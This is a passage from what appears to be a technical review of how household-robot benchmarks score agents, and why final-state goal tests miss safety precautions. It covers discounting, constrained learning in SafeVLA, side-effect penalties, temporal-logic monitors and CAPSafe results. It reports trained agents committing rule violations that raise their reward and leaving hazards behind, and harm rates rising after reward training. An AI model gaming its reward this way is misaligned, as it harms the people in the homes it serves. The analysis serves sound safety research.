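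The effects of failure risk and path weighting multiply. If an agent would otherwise match a 50-step demonstration but takes five extra steps as precautions, each with a 2% risk of failure, its expected score is $0.90 \times 0.91 \approx 0.82$. The penalty needed to make mitigation worthwhile then rises from about 0.10 to 0.18. A designer could remove the part of this reduction due to path weighting by including the precautions in the demonstration, which would lengthen the allowance by the same number of steps.

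The Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Workshop's *EmbodiedBench Challenge* (2026) tests models that plan from images and instructions on two sets of tasks, one household (EB-ALFRED) and one navigation. It ranks teams by their average success rate on the two sets and breaks ties in favour of fewer steps per episode. None of its published metrics measures safety. Extra steps taken as a precaution lower a team's rank only if it ties with another team, but ties are more plausible than in the BEHAVIOR Challenge because each episode counts only as a success or a failure.

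Entrants in the final stage could submit a retrained model, a modified planner, or both, as long as they did not change the scoring code. A team could therefore set its planner to stop as soon as the goal appears to be met, which would shorten episodes and could only help in a tie. A score can thus influence an agent's behaviour through developers' choices, even if nobody trains a model on it.

### What discounting adds

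In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Most methods discount later rewards, so the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in *SafeVLA*, a study of safety training for household robots. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing, this value makes success at step 50 worth 0.605 and success at step 55 worth 0.575. Five mitigation steps before the reward therefore cost 4.9% of its value, however long the task is.

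The reward lost to discounting depends heavily on how many steps the simulator takes per second. At BEHAVIOR's 30 steps per second, a five-second detour takes 150 steps, which would reduce the value of success by 78% at $\gamma = 0.99$ but by only 1.5% at $\gamma = 0.9999$. If the agent receives the reward as soon as the goal is true, later mitigation doesn't reduce the reward's value, but if the agent has to issue Stop first, every precaution delays the reward.

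Discounting also shrinks penalties. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps after the mistake (33 seconds in BEHAVIOR) has about 0.004% of its full weight. Even if a simulator kept running until the food in an open fridge had spoiled, an agent trained with this discount would hardly respond to the harm.

Giving partial credit at every step doesn't make the reward sensitive to what happens along the way. If the reward at each step is the change in $Q$, the undiscounted rewards of an episode with $n$ steps add up to

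$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(Q(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1})\bigr) = Q(s_n) - Q(s_0).$$

All the intermediate values cancel. The agent gets more frequent feedback, but its total still depends only on the first and last states.

### Training on goal predicates

The first BEHAVIOR experiments don't show whether agents respond to these incentives. Srivastava and colleagues used $Q$ as the training reward, but their agents were too weak to exploit it. Most agents failed even when they started one second before the end of a successful human demonstration, and all failed when they started ten seconds before the end. Agents consistently completed two activities when the researchers turned off realistic physics and let them see the full state of the home, but these changes also removed many of the accidents that a careless robot could cause.

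More recent entrants use success to select training data. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Openpi Comet*, describe the system that came second in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. They let a trained robot controller attempt the tasks from slightly altered starting positions, added the successful attempts to the human demonstrations and retrained the controller. They did this three times, with about 8,500 attempts per round, and kept about 2,500 for training after removing duplicates and balancing the tasks. This raised $Q$ on the validation set from 0.19 after pre-training to 0.22.

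A filter of this kind keeps both safe and unsafe successes, and it can change the proportion of each. Suppose half of a robot's attempts are careful and succeed 20% of the time, while the careless half succeed 30% of the time. Careless attempts then make up 60% of those that pass the filter. If the retrained robot copied that mixture, their share would rise to 69% after the second round and 77% after the third. Qu and colleagues kept the human demonstrations in the training data, which would weaken this drift. If carelessness made success less likely, the filter would favour careful attempts instead. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, recommend choosing training data with safety in mind.

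### SafeVLA and constrained learning

Zhang and colleagues compared training on success alone with training that also accounts for safety. Their robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks are to find an object, to pick one up, and to fetch one, which combines the other two. They run in AI2-THOR, the simulator that ALFRED uses, with a collection of 150,000 generated indoor scenes.

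A robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it breaks a safety rule. The rules cover five situations:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that it saw earlier but no longer sees
- damaging fragile objects near its target
- making a precariously placed object fall
- touching dangerous equipment, such as an active stovetop

All the fine-tuned versions started from one model that had learned by imitating demonstrations. One received rewards for the task only. Another had the safety costs subtracted from its reward. The third used constrained learning, which maximises the expected task reward $J_r$ while keeping the expected cost $J_c$ below a limit $b$:

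$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The method multiplies the cost by a weight $\lambda$, which rises while $J_c$ is above $b$ and falls while it is below. Zhang and colleagues set $b$ to 20% of the cost that training on the task alone had settled at. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per episode.

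| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting model) | 43.0%; 13.5 | 86.0%; 10.3 | 14.0%; 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| Task reward minus safety costs | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| Constrained learning | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Constrained learning reduced safety violations across the three tasks by 84% compared with training on the task alone, and it had the highest success rate of the four methods on every task. The robots trained on the task alone had therefore been breaking safety rules unnecessarily. Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward worked less well and did not reduce violations at all on the pick-up task.

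The evidence that task-only training made the robots more dangerous is weaker. Safety cost fell on two tasks and tripled on fetching, where the success rate also rose from 14.0% to 60.5%. A robot that gets further into a task has more chances to hit something, and the cost per successful fetch fell from about 100 to 72. The starting model also had an unusually low cost. Two other imitation-trained models fetched objects about as rarely but had costs of 32.4 and 41.4.

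The task-trained robot failed more often in episodes with a higher safety cost, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. Many of its violations were collisions, which slow a robot down, so in this setting the task reward already discourages some of them. It doesn't discourage leaving a burner on in the same way, because the burner doesn't get in the robot's way.

The effect on stopping was clearest when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. The imitation-trained model had an average cost of 14.6, the task-trained model 71.7 and the constrained model 2.2. The task-trained robot collided repeatedly without making progress, while the constrained one often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving.

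The incentives account for this difference. If only success is rewarded, carrying on is never worse than giving up, however small the chance of success $p$. If success earns 1 point, each violation loses the robot $\lambda$ points, and it expects $c$ more violations, carrying on is worthwhile only when $p > \lambda c$. However, this concerns giving up on a hopeless task. None of the five rules requires the robot to switch off an appliance after finishing, so SafeVLA doesn't test whether training affects that choice.

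The safety term also depended on training scenes that contained hazards, since a robot that never meets a hazard in training can learn little from a penalty for it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same constrained method in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous situations, its cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a robot to recognise when it is close to an unsafe state and then to concentrate on recovering rather than on the task. Across five benchmarks, its costs were 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object in a simulated home a health value that falls with excessive force, extreme temperature or contact with liquid. In its experiments, adding this damage signal to the reinforcement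 learning reward reduced damage.

### When a precaution costs reward

Experiments with software agents come closer to the choice between stopping and mitigating, because their precautions take effort and don't help with the task. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on simulated workflows, such as completing computing jobs within an authorised budget. In the conflict tasks, breaking a rule earned more reward, but there was always a permitted solution. One version of the model received only the task reward, while another lost 1 point if its history contained any violation.

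On 32 unfamiliar tasks, both versions did all the required work, but the share completed without a violation was 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone and 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty. During training, some violations appeared on tasks where Shen had not observed any before. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks involved such conflicts, the model went on to commit violations that increased its reward in 97.9% of attempts at one type of task.

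Shen generalises the threshold calculated above for ALFRED, proving that the best rule-abiding behaviour is optimal exactly when the fixed penalty for breaking the rules exceeds the extra reward available from breaking them. Path-weighted scoring creates the same kind of conflict whenever mitigation makes the agent's path longer than the demonstration.

A penalty for damage can still fail to encourage checking if the hazard is rare. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied agents that carry out harmless requests with software tools. In their setting, acting directly occasionally causes serious damage, while checking first always lowers the reward slightly. If the hazard has probability $p$, the damage lowers the reward by $D$ and the check lowers it by $c$, checking raises the average reward only when $pD > c$. If one home in ten has the hazard and a check lowers the reward by 0.05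 points, the penalty for damage has to be more than 0.5 points.

Dong and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it with GRPO, a common method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. On a benchmark called CAPE-Bench, the share of hazardous episodes in which the model caused harm rose from 31.2% to 86.3%, even though the reward penalised harm. Multiplying the penalties by four or eight did not solve the problem, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. With a constrained version of GRPO, similar in principle to SafeVLA's method, the share was 91.4%. When the researchers gave extra weight to the worst outcomes instead, the share fell to zero on CAPE-Bench, but on another benchmark it fell only from 91.6% before training to 66.5%.

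Training on success does not always make a particular error more common. *CriticHack* (2026) tested a robot that had to open the correct drawer. Five training runs with the simulator's own measure of task completion raised the success rate and left the rate of wrong-object failures unchanged. Training with a learned model that judged the task visually raised both rates. This would be expected if opening the wrong drawer brought no benefit under the simulator's measure. Together with the software experiments, it suggests that a goal test does little to correct hazards it does not measure, and that precautions disappear when they also reduce reward.

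### Instructions as a rival explanation

Many of the planners in household safety tests are general-purpose language models, which may never have trained on ALFRED's or BEHAVIOR's scores. Such a model might leave the burner on because the instruction asks for a fried egg and doesn't mention the burner. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found no mention of training specifically for safety in embodied planning in the public documentation of the models it tested, though it cautions that this documentation may be incomplete. For these models, the instruction explains the lit burner more directly than a benchmark's scoring rule does.

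Missing instructions are probably not the whole explanation, because a reminder about safety often fails to solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found that a generic reminder raised the safe success rate of robot controllers only from 9.84% to 10.11%, and Farag and colleagues found that abstract guidelines helped only proprietary language models. But these results don't show that scoring is to blame. The model may not recognise the hazard, may not know how to remove it, or may have learned from demonstrations that leave the precaution out.

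Dong and colleagues' experiment separates the effects of prompts and reward on software agents. On CAPE-Bench, a cautious prompt changed Qwen3-8B's harm rate from 31.2% to 35.5%, while training raised it to 86.3%. Reward can therefore have a far larger effect than a prompt, at least when researchers train a model on it directly.

A household version would start with one model and vary the instruction and the training reward independently. Half of the test episodes would give only the chore, and half would also ask the agent to leave the home safe. One copy of the model would get no further training, and three others would be trained on the final-state score, its path-weighted version, and the final-state score with a penalty for hazards, respectively. In every test episode, the agent would have to issue Stop itself and would have enough time after meeting the goal to turn off a burner or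 close the fridge. Researchers would record which hazards it removed before stopping, and would separately ask it to remove each hazard to check that it could.

If the instruction is the main cause, the untrained model should leave hazards behind when given only the chore and remove them when asked. If the reward is the main cause, mitigation should decline after final-state training even with the same instruction, decline further with path weighting, and recover with the safety penalty. Detecting a fall in mitigation from 40% to 30% of episodes with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 350 independent episodes per condition. It would also take several training runs for each reward, since behavior can differ between runs.

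## What a final-state test can and cannot express

A final-state score can reward a precaution only if the precaution changes the final state, as turning off a burner does. Doing two steps in the right order may leave the same final state as doing them in the wrong order, and then no set of goal predicates can detect the difference. An agent may still take such precautions because of its instructions or training.

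### Two orders with the same last state

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark that runs in BEHAVIOR's simulator, gives a simple example. A robot has to put an apple on a plate, but when it opens the cabinet it finds that the plate is stained. It can wipe the plate before or after placing the apple, but only wiping it first keeps the apple off the dirt. The table describes the home by two facts, the condition of the plate and the position of the apple.

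| Moment | Wipe, then place | Place, then wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Stained plate, apple on counter | Stained plate, apple on counter |
| After the first action | Clean plate, apple on counter | Stained plate, apple on plate |
| After the second action | Clean plate, apple on plate | Clean plate, apple on plate |

Suppose the score $F$ for an episode with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ depends only on the last state, so that $F = f(s_n)$ for some function $f$. Two episodes that end in the same state then get the same score, even if one meets a safety condition and the other breaks it. This is true for any $f$, so adding predicates or changing their weights makes no difference.

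Several refinements fail on the same example because they score both plans equally. ALFRED's path weighting does so because both plans have two actions, and comparing the last state with the first does so because the episodes share both states. The accumulated form of BEHAVIOR's logical disarrangement uses the whole trace but ignores the order of events, so it counts the same three changes for either plan: the stain disappears, the apple leaves the counter, and the apple arrives on the plate.

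The argument does depend on the two last states being exactly equal. If the simulator also tracked dirt on the apple, they would differ.

### Adding safety predicates to the goal

Residual hazards are easier to handle, because a designer can add "the stove is off" and "the fridge is closed" to the goal condition without any new mechanism. Lu and colleagues write the stove condition as `(not toggled ?stove)`, in notation much like that of BEHAVIOR's goals. The addition also helps with BEHAVIOR's ending rule, because an egg-frying episode then continues until the robot has turned off the burner.

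The annotations in *IS-Bench* suggest roughly how many risks this repair could cover. Of its 388 risks, 75.8% require a precaution after a risky action, such as turning off the stove after use, and 24.2% require one beforehand. Many of the precautions taken afterward could become goal predicates. For those needed beforehand, a goal predicate can check that the robot took the precaution, but not that it did so before the risky action.

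Adding safety predicates can give partial credit to a robot that does nothing. If a BEHAVIOR goal has four literals that are all false at the start, and a designer adds six safety conditions that are already true, a robot that does nothing gets a $Q$ of 0.6.

A larger problem is the length of the list. If a home has 300 independent true-or-false facts and the goal names 20, $2^{280}$ states still satisfy it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) accepts that designers can penalise each disruption explicitly in a narrow set of environments, but argues that this takes too much human input in complex and varied ones.

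*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects this difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The original problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. STRIPS solves it by assuming that any fact an action doesn't add or delete stays the same. A goal designer has to state what *should* stay unchanged, and no equally simple convention works for that. A rule that nothing else may change would forbid a robot from dirtying a pan while cooking, and would penalise it when a resident moves a chair.

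### Conditions on disturbing and restoring

Weld and Etzioni (1994) made an early proposal for shortening the list in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They proposed two kinds of standing condition that apply whatever the goal is.

Let $C$ be a condition with variables, such as "$x$ is closed", and let $\theta$ be a choice of objects for those variables. A plan satisfies the two kinds of condition if, for every $\theta$:

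- **dont-disturb($C$)**: if $C\theta$ holds in $s_0$, it also holds in $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$
- **restore($C$)**: if $C\theta$ holds in $s_0$, it also holds in $s_n$, unless the goal requires the opposite

Because the conditions can contain variables, a single line, restore(closed($x$)), covers every drawer, cupboard and fridge in the home. Both conditions refer back to the start, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. This also means that dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

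A restore condition tests only the last state, using the first as a reference, while a dont-disturb condition also depends on every state in between. If $C$ is "no food is on a stained surface", the restore condition accepts both ways of serving the apple, but the dont-disturb condition rejects placing the apple first, because that action makes $C$ false.

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb conditions above the goal, and the goal above restore conditions. Their software agent would refuse to free disk space if the only way to do so was to delete files without backups. But the agent would leave a drawer open if it couldn't carry out an order otherwise.

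They also explain how a planner can find mitigation steps for itself. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks whether any of its effects would break a dont-disturb condition. If so, it can look for a way to make the action harmless, or reject the action and try another. Placing the apple breaks the condition only while the plate is stained, so the planner can add "the plate is clean" as a subgoal to achieve before placing the apple. For restore conditions, it first plans for the goal and then adds clean-up steps. It has to check those steps too, because wiping a countertop can drop crumbs on a clean floor.

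This second stage can fail if the first has already chosen an action that makes an irreversible mess. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they studied, and suggest that most actions in a kitchen are reversible. For those that are not, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, they propose another kind of condition, which limits how much of a resource the agent uses. Their method also assumes that the agent knows the full initial state, causes every change and can predict every effect. None of these assumptions holds for a robot in an occupied home, and somebody still has to decide which conditions to write down.

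### Measuring side effects without a list

Later researchers tried to avoid writing conditions at all, by penalising an agent for its overall effect on the world. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, representing how the world would or should have been. The deviation of the actual state from this baseline is measured by $d$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes penalties for deviating from a baseline as typical of research on side effects.

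The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but using it makes the agent responsible for changes that others cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing throughout the episode. This removes the incentive to interfere with the customer but creates an incentive to undo the task. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. A final-state score prevents this because the goal has to hold when the episode ends.

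The third baseline assumes that the agent skipped only its last action. Each change then counts once, and undoing it later brings no benefit, even when that would be a useful correction. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind can then blow in and knock over a vase. This baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door but, like $Q$, doesn't reward the mitigation step of closing it.

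The deviation measure $d$ also needs care. If it recorded only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, breaking one vase would cost as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr),$$

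where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. In the simplest version, $R(x; y)$ in a predictable world is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it cannot.

The apple example has four possible states, since the plate is stained or clean and the apple is on the counter or on the plate. Suppose the robot can remove a stain but can't put it back. From the start it can reach all four states, but once it has wiped the plate it can reach only two, so $d = 0.5$ from then on. With the starting state as the baseline, wiping first incurs a penalty of 0.5 after each of the two actions, or 1 in total. Placing the apple first incurs a penalty of 0.5 only after the second action. Wiping first, the safe order, therefore gets twice the penalty. With the third baseline, both orders get a penalty of 0.5.

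The calculation goes wrong because it counts every lost possibility, including those nobody wants, such as getting the stain back. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection with a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste. The penalty may favor a reaction that produces less waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless. They conclude that designers still have to specify which effects are bad, which these measures were meant to make unnecessary. A baseline can provide a broad check on unexpected damage in a kitchen, but it doesn't replace a rule about food and dirty plates.

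### Rules about the whole trace

A designer who knows the rule still has to state it precisely. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) extended the planning language PDDL for an international planning competition. A plan was previously valid if its last state satisfied the goal, but in PDDL3 the whole sequence of states has to satisfy it. Conditions without a temporal operator still apply only to the last state, so old goals keep their meaning.

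The new labels include `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once` and `sometime-before`. One of Gerevini and Long's examples is a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it. The rule about metal in the microwave has the same form:

`(always (not (and (running microwave) (inside spoon microwave))))`

Designers can attach such a rule to a whole domain, so that it applies to every task there. They can also turn it into a preference with a numerical penalty, so that violating it lowers the plan's quality but doesn't invalidate the plan. PDDL3's constraints describe states, while *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes constraints on actions, such as refuelling a truck before driving it.

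PDDL3 draws on linear temporal logic, which computer scientists developed for programs that run forever. A household episode ends, which changes what some formulas mean. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines the finite version, LTLf, which adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Notation | True at step $i$ if |
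|---|---|---|
| Next | $\bigcirc\varphi$ | there is a step $i+1$, and $\varphi$ is true there |
| Until | $\varphi \,\mathrm{U}\, \psi$ | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$ |
| Eventually | $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some step from $i$ to the last |
| Always | $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to the last |

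A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The rule for the apple is

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{apple on plate} \wedge \text{plate stained}).$$

Wiping first satisfies it, and placing first breaks it after one action.

LTLf can also express an ordinary final-state goal. The last step is the only one without a successor, so $\neg\bigcirc\text{true}$ is true there and nowhere else. "The goal $G$ holds at the end" becomes

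$$\Diamond(\neg\bigcirc\text{true} \wedge G).$$

Some rules that seem to be about the whole trace depend only on its last state. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ and $\Diamond\Box\varphi$ reduce to "$\varphi$ is true at the last step". Another example is the rule "If the fridge is open, close it again", written $\Box(\text{open} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{closed})$. If the fridge is closed at the end, every earlier opening has a later closing, and if it is open at the end, the rule fails at the last step. The rule is therefore equivalent to the goal predicate "the fridge is closed". Both allow the fridge to stand open for an hour in the middle of the episode. A deadline for closing it would rule that out, but a test of the last state could not check whether the deadline was met.

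### An automaton for a hygiene rule

Some rules depend on an event that is already over. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a benchmark that applies LTLf to robot motion, include one against cross-contamination. After touching raw food, the robot must not touch anything clean until it has sanitised itself. A version for chicken and dishes is

$$\Box\bigl(\text{touches chicken} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{touches dish} \;\mathrm{W}\; \text{washes})\bigr).$$

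W stands for "weak until". It works like U, except that the robot need not wash if it never touches a dish afterwards.

A monitor can check this rule with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of memory states that makes one move per step. As Huang and colleagues note, every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. If only one of the three events happens at a time, the automaton for this rule needs three memory states. It starts in Clear. Touching chicken moves it from Clear to Contaminated, and washing moves it back. Touching a dish has no effect in Clear, but in Contaminated it moves the automaton to Violated, where it stays.

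Suppose a robot has to put chicken in a pan and a clean bowl on the table, and it washes its gripper at some point. The table below shows how the automaton's state changes when the robot does these steps in two different orders.

| Step | First robot | Memory | Second robot | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waits | Clear | Waits | Clear |
| 1 | Puts chicken in pan | Contaminated | Puts chicken in pan | Contaminated |
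| 2 | Washes gripper | Clear | Puts bowl on table | Violated |
| 3 | Puts bowl on table | Clear | Washes gripper | Violated |

If the simulator tracks only the positions of objects and the cleanliness of the gripper, both homes end in the same state. The automaton still distinguishes the episodes and identifies step 2 as the second robot's mistake. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for robot arms, uses only rules built from "always" and "weak until" because each violation of such rules happens at a definite step. A rule that something must eventually happen can fail only when the trace ends, so its result depends on the ending rule.

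Replacing W with U would make the hygiene rule stricter, because an episode that ended in Contaminated would also fail. The rule would then cover the residual hazard of a robot that never washes.

### Storing the automaton's memory in the state

Defenders of final-state scoring can reasonably reply that the temporal rule becomes a final-state test again if the state includes the automaton's memory. Let $q_t$ be that memory after step $t$, so that the full state of the home is $(s_t, q_t)$. A trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton accepts $q_n$, and for the hygiene rule the accepted memory states are Clear and Contaminated. This condition is a predicate on the last state because $q_n$ is part of that state.

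Planning researchers use this construction routinely because it lets planners designed for final-state goals handle temporal ones. Torres and Baier, in *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*, describe the general approach, which is to build an automaton from the formula and add facts to the state that record the automaton's possible runs.

The reply avoids the equal-last-state argument without refuting it, because the extra memory makes the two robots end in different states. The limits of a final-state test therefore depend on what the state records. If the state contained the whole trace, a final-state test could express any rule about the trace.

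Household simulators already store some history, such as an apple's past temperatures in BEHAVIOR and the accumulated damage to a glass in *OopsieVerse*. A designer could also give the apple a "contaminated" state that becomes true when it touches a stained plate and stays true after the robot wipes the plate. The ordinary goal predicate "the apple is not contaminated" would then be false if the robot put the apple on the plate before wiping it.

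However, the state stores only the history that someone chose to include. An automaton for the hygiene rule does not record that the robot ran the microwave with a spoon inside. The construction lets a final-state test check the order of events, but someone must still list every relevant rule.

Using an automaton to check rules also changes what an agent needs to know. Peng and colleagues point out that when the state includes the automaton's memory, whether a rule has been broken depends only on the current state. This helps with training because most reinforcement learning methods assume it of their rewards. But a robot's camera doesn't show the automaton's memory. If the gripper looks the same before and after it touches the chicken, the robot has to remember the contact to follow the rule.

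### Hazards that begin after the last state

Neither goal predicates nor temporal rules can detect an event that happens after the recording stops. In LTLf, "always" means "through the last step". If two episodes have identical traces, any score computed from the trace is the same for both, even if a pot catches fire ten minutes later in only one of the homes. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the memory contains only past events.

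A rule can still forbid the cause of a delayed hazard if that cause, such as an open fridge, is visible before the run ends. If nobody has listed the cause, the evaluator has to find out what would happen next. LTLf cannot do this within a single trace because, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain, linear-time logics describe the runs that actually happen, not the ones that are possible.

Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by simulating two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting after the action and the other from the baseline. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact in the next state, so a comparison at that moment finds no damage, but it later breaks, and only in the first future. Comparing the futures at a single later moment would miss any harm that came after it, so they compare every later step and give the step $k$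 steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$.

With these weights, permanent damage that begins $K$ steps ahead has a total weight of $\gamma^K$. This works for a vase that breaks two steps later, but slow household hazards get almost no weight, as they do under discounting in training. Food that spoils after two hours, or 216,000 steps in BEHAVIOR, would have less than a billionth of its full weight even with $\gamma = 0.9999$. An evaluator could use longer steps or a different weighting, and would have to decide separately how long to keep the simulation running. The simulator also has to model the process that does the harm. If its food never spoils, milk in an open fridge will still be fresh after two more simulated hours.

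A forecast also depends on what the agent is assumed to do. Lindner and colleagues criticise forecasts in which the agent stops after its current action, because in such a forecast an agent that has just jumped can never prepare to land. This is less of a problem at the end of an episode, when the robot has finished and can reasonably be assumed to do nothing. The residents are harder to predict, and whether the milk in the open fridge spoils depends on how soon one of them closes the door.

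## Experiments with complete written plans

The blind spots of a final-state test would matter little if agents that reached the goal nearly always did so safely. Researchers can test this by having a language model write a complete plan in advance, running the plan in a simulator, and checking safety conditions as well as the goal. If the simulator leaves out cameras and physical movement, any hazard comes from the plan itself.

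### CAPSafe

Farag and colleagues built CAPSafe's 243 tasks from 18 types of chore, such as making coffee, boiling a potato and covering lamps. A scene contains 96 objects on average, and a task takes about 22 steps. The model receives a full description of the scene, including which plate is dirty, which spoon is metal and which potato has expired, and writes the whole plan at once. A text-based simulator then carries it out. A program checks before each action whether it would be hazardous in the current state, and checks after the last action for remaining hazards such as a lit burner. Every task has at least one safe solution.

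CAPSafe measures task success with an ordinary final-state score, so checking the same plans for safety shows how many unsafe plans pass. The basic prompt contains two solved examples from hazard-free homes and does not mention safety. With this prompt, Gemini-3-pro met the goal in 93.4% of tasks but did so safely in 35.8%. Of its 227 successful plans, 140 were unsafe.

Other prompts included examples in which the plan avoids hazards, general safety guidelines, or both. A final version included both and also had the model review its plan for hazards before the simulator ran it. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate.

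| Model | Basic prompt | Safe examples and guidelines | The same, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 93.4%; 35.8% | 93.8%; 76.1% | 90.1%; 78.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 82.3%; 25.9% | 82.3%; 53.5% | 78.6%; 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.1%; 25.1% | 79.8%; 53.1% | 60.9%; 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.4%; 16.5% | 71.6%; 41.6% | 67.9%; 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5%; 16.0% | 65.4%; 37.0% | 64.0%; 36.4% |
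| Qwen3-32B | 55.6%; 15.6% | 53.1%; 31.3% | 51.2%; 30.6% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 42.0%; 11.9% | 44.4%; 26.7% | 42.4%; 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0%; 11.9% | 28.4%; 18.9% | 21.9%; 15.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.4%; 10.7% | 22.6%; 15.6% | 18.9%; 10.7% |

With safe examples and guidelines, Gemini-3-pro's safe success rate more than doubled and its success rate did not fall. It could therefore have avoided most of its unsafe successes without failing more tasks. The review added only five more safe successes, which could easily be chance because each model had a single run. The review helped Claude-Sonnet-4.5 more, but it made GPT-5-mini fail so many tasks that its safe success rate fell.

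The share of hazard-free plans is a poor substitute for the safe success rate because it includes plans that fail. With the basic prompt, Gemini-3-pro and the much weaker Qwen3-4B each produced 91 hazard-free plans, but 87 of Gemini-3-pro's met the goal, compared with only 29 of Qwen3-4B's. A plan that goes wrong early may avoid hazards only because it never reaches the microwave or the stove.

Guidelines alone raised Gemini-3-pro's safe success rate from 35.8% to 67.5%, so missing instructions explain much of its unsafe planning. The same guidelines raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 16.0% to 18.5%, while safe examples alone raised it to 39.5%. Weaker models seem unable to apply a precaution unless an example plan includes it.

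The models had perfect information about the scene, so perception errors cannot explain the remaining failures. Simple ignorance of the hazards cannot explain them either, since Qwen3-32B correctly classified 92.6% of single actions as safe or unsafe in a separate test, but no prompt raised its share of hazard-free plans above 51%. Farag and colleagues also let models alternate between planning and acting, but saw no significant improvement in preliminary tests. They suggest that this is because the models already had complete information about the scene before they started.

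Across the models that reviewed their plans, an average of 67% of unsafe episodes had only execution hazards, 19% had only residual hazards and 14% had both. Extra goal predicates such as "the fridge is closed" could therefore have exposed at most a third of the unsafe episodes. For Gemini-3-pro, however, residual hazards accounted for 62% of unsafe episodes. This may be partly because the guidelines warn about contamination, fire and unsuitable containers but do not mention closing doors or switching things off afterwards.

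When a reviewed plan involved a hazard, it left the hazard in place in 57% of cases, corrected it in 32%, for example by washing a dirty plate, and used a safer object instead in 11%. Gemini-3-pro dealt with about 70% of the hazards it encountered.

Not all of these failures are serious, since an episode counts as unsafe whether the hazard is an open cabinet or metal in a running microwave. However, GPT-5-mini and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 still triggered roughly 15% of the hazards rated high-severity.

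### SafePlan-Bench and Safe-Align

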